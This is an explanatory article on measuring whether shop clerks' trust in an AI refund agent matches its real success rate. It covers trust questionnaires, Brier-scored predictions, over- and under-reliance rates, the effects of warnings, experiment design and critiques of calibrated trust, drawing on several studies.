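Suppose the shop gives half its clerks a new screen that shows the agent's test results and leaves the other half with the old one. After a month, the manager wants to know whether the new screen has brought the clerks' trust closer to the agent's actual success rate. She can give them a questionnaire about trust, ask them to predict the agent's results, or look at which of its proposals they accept.

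### Trust questionnaires

Most researchers measure users' trust in AI with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use one. The most popular questionnaire was written in 2000 for older kinds of automation. It has seven statements about trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five about distrust. Researchers often reverse the distrust scores and average all 12 into a single number.

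Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then fill in this questionnaire. Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale from distrust to trust, which fitted poorly. A fall in the clerks' combined score may therefore mean that they feel less confident in the agent, more wary of it, or both.

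The bigger problem for the manager is that questionnaire scores and success rates are in different units. If the average score rises from 4.8 to 5.5 out of 7, she can't tell whether the clerks now trust an agent that succeeds 90% of the time too much or too little. Rescaling the scores doesn't help. If she converts a five-point scale to run from 0 to 1, a clerk who ticks "agree" for every statement scores 0.75, but this doesn't mean the clerk thinks the agent succeeds 75% of the time.

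*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. Most often, the researchers checked whether people rated a more reliable system higher than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people can pass this test and still trust both systems too much.

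### Predictions

A prediction has the same unit as a success rate. The manager can ask each clerk, "How many of the next 20 simple returns will the agent get right?", and ask separately about damage claims. She should look at each clerk's answer as well as the average. If the agent's success rate is 90%, and half the clerks say 20 while the other half say 16, the average of 18 is correct even though every clerk is off by two.

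To reward good predictions, she can use the Brier score. For a single run it is

(q − x)²

where q is the predicted probability of success and x is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. If the true success rate is p, the score will average

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is smallest when q equals p, so a clerk does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some rules that seem sensible are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between q and x, a clerk who believed the success rate was 80% would lose 0.32 on average by saying so and only 0.20 by saying 100%. Ventura and colleagues paid a bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy, which could also distort answers, because an extreme guess can be a way to get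 into the top 10%.

The Brier score needs many runs to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a clerk who predicts 90% will average 0.09, and one who thinks the agent never fails will average 0.10. If the manager already knows the success rate from a large test, she can pay clerks by the Brier score but measure calibration directly as (q − p)², where q is the clerk's prediction and p is the known success rate.

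She can also ask for a prediction on each proposal. A clerk can then improve her Brier score by giving higher probabilities to the proposals that turn out to be right, instead of saying 90% every time.

### Accepting and rejecting

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. A count of how often people agree with the system does not separate the two, and it includes cases where they would have reached the same answer alone.

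For this reason, many researchers have participants answer before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten of the 22 used measures that count only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's, like the switching rates in the Nobel experiment.

If the answer is an amount, such as compensation for a damaged kettle, researchers can use the weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as the degree to which people shift towards the advice. If a clerk first thinks of £20, the agent proposes £40 and she settles on £35, she has moved £15 of the £20 gap, so the weight is 0.75.

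Answering before seeing the AI's advice makes people think, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in a shop where clerks see the agent's proposal immediately. The manager could instead slip a few old proposals she knows are wrong into the queue, with payment switched off. She should tell the clerks beforehand that she sometimes does this.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust because, as Wischnewski and colleagues note, people may rely on a system just to reduce their workload. If clerks predict that one proposal in five will be wrong and still approve all of them, the manager should look at their workload before trying to change their beliefs.

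### A warning that only makes people more cautious

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, and the new screen adds a warning that it can make mistakes. These are the results for 1,000 proposals on each screen:

| Measure | Old screen | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Average predicted success rate | 94% | 86% |
| Right proposals accepted | 855 of 900 (95%) | 684 of 900 (76%) |
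| Wrong proposals accepted | 80 of 100 (80%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| Share of accepted proposals that are wrong | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The average prediction is as far off as it was before the warning, having gone from four points too high to four points too low. Clerks also accept a fifth fewer right proposals and a fifth fewer wrong ones, as they would if they ignored the warning's meaning and rejected one proposal in five at random. The rows for trust ratings and wrong proposals don't show either problem, so the warning could look like a success to someone who read only those.

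The warning prevents 16 wrong acceptances and causes 171 wrong rejections. If rejecting a right proposal costs the shop £2 in extra work, the warning saves money only if accepting a wrong proposal costs more than 171 × £2 / 16, or about £21. At £10 per wrong acceptance, the shop loses £182 on the 1,000 proposals, and at £40 it gains £298.

Even at £40, the shop would lose less if clerks rejected every proposal and did the work themselves. That would cost £1,800, while mistakes would cost £3,290 with the old screen and £2,992 with the warning. When a warning makes people reject proposals at random, either keeping the old screen or not relying on the agent at all is always at least as good. A warning is worth having if it helps people choose which proposals to reject.

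Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three designs on 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common. These are the results for the logic questions, when the advice differed from the person's first answer:

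| Form of the advice | Took good advice | Took bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced the use of bad advice by 18 percentage points and the use of good advice by 14, though the drop for good advice was not statistically significant. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right. Among 1,000 disputed answers, half of them right, highlighting would prevent 90 switches to a wrong answer and 70 to a right one. If 900 were right, it would prevent 18 switches to a wrong answer and 126 to a right one.

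The reminder was the only design that significantly raised the ratio of good advice taken to bad advice taken, but not for the jars. This was one significant result among 12 comparisons of that ratio, so it could easily be due to chance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates accepting an AI's answers too often or too rarely from accepting the wrong ones. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and with one who accepts the AI's answers as often as the people did but picks the best occasions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with law school questions and found that participants had accepted the AI's answers too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong answers. The main analysis exaggerates that loss because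 its ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version supported the same conclusion.

### Designing the experiment

To test whether a screen improves calibration, the manager should vary the agent as well as the screen. She could use recorded runs from two agents, one that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 95%, and show each agent's runs on both screens. A good screen should bring people's predictions closer to 70% for the weaker agent and 95% for the stronger one. If she tested only the weaker agent, a screen that made people distrust everything could look like an improvement.

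Participants should also see different runs, drawn at random. With a 90% agent, some people will see no failures in their first ten runs and others will see two or more, as in the example of the thousand shops. If everyone instead sees the same nine successes and one failure, a participant who assumes that the success rate is whatever she has just seen will say 90% and appear perfectly calibrated. With random runs, her estimate would typically be off by about nine percentage points. A fixed sequence therefore can't show whether a screen helps people who have been lucky or unlucky, and anything odd about that sequence, such as an early failure, affects everyone.

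Random runs also let the manager measure directly how much luck influences people, by calculating how far the average prediction rises with each extra success that participants happened to see in ten runs. It rises by ten points if people copy the success rate they see, but should rise by only about half a point if they give full weight to 200 earlier test runs shown on the screen.

Some researchers already build in part of this variation. *Learning to Trust* (2026) drew the AI's confidence score at random on every trial. Ventura and colleagues used five sets of 15 cases in random order, but made sure each set contained certain kinds of error, so chance alone did not determine what people saw.

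The number of participants the manager needs depends on how many wrong outputs each one sees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 80% to 64%, she needs about 120 decisions on wrong outputs for each screen. If each person handles 20 proposals from an agent that is right 90% of the time, that takes 60 people per screen. With an agent that is right 99% of the time, it takes 600. In practice she needs more, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. She can't avoid this by adding errors, because participants would then be judging a less reliable agent. She also needs varied tasks, since Bo and colleagues got different results from logic questions and questions about jars. Ideally the participants should be clerks, though Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices.

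Participants need to know the payoff for each outcome, and the experimenter should pay and judge them by the same payoffs. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) give an example in which booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents and booking a delayed one loses $1. Turning down a punctual flight loses 50 cents and turning down a delayed one earns 80 cents. The best choice is then to turn down any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. If the chance is 40%, someone who knows the payoffs will refuse the flight, while someone who is trying to guess correctly will book it. An experimenter who had not explained the payoffs could mistake the booking for poor judgement. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions, and only ten had given participants enough information to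 work out the best decision.

Payment can also distort people's answers. Bo and colleagues paid for correct answers both before and after the advice, and note that some people may have given two different answers to improve their chance of earning something. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, would remove that incentive.

Finally, the manager should repeat the test after a few weeks of normal use, with new runs. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time. The test is also worth repeating after a change of model. In one study that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, people who had seen a system drop from 100% to 80% reliability rated it less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout.

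### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

A user can trust a system as much as its reliability warrants and still make a bad decision. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI system correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to trust the system about distance, but he might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

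Benk and Sokol object that many questions have no known correct answer. They also argue that measures of calibration leave out the hardest part of such decisions, which is working out the aims and the options. The AI's advice may even change what the user wants. Experimenters often avoid these difficulties by replacing the real decision with a simpler one that they can score. The clerks' trust in an agent that applies the shop's refund policy correctly could be perfectly calibrated even if the policy drives customers away.

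The measures can also mislead in the settings they were designed for. Over-reliance rates score each decision by its outcome, so a sensible decision can count as a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications with the same AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Good reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. In another of the paper's examples, two people follow an AI's advice exactly when it is right, but the AI is right only 10% of the time. One person is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so they end up with 82% and 55% of answers right.

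The framework of Guo and colleagues answers much of this second criticism. It compares people's decisions with the best they could have made with the information they had, so an unlucky loan does not count as a mistake, and it measures losses in money or points. Benk and Sokol correctly reply that the framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. But many tasks that people delegate to agents meet this condition, including refunds, where the manager can also put a price on both kinds of error. For that work, calibrated trust is a sensible aim, as long as she also checks that the new screen lowers the total cost of mistakes and clerks' time.

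Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that judging a decision by its process is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Their criticism applies best to questions like whether the shop should have a more generous policy. The manager can still check the facts an AI system's answer relies on, such as what competitors offer, and knowing how often the system gets such facts right is useful. But she has to decide for herself what the policy is for and whether the system has considered the right alternatives.
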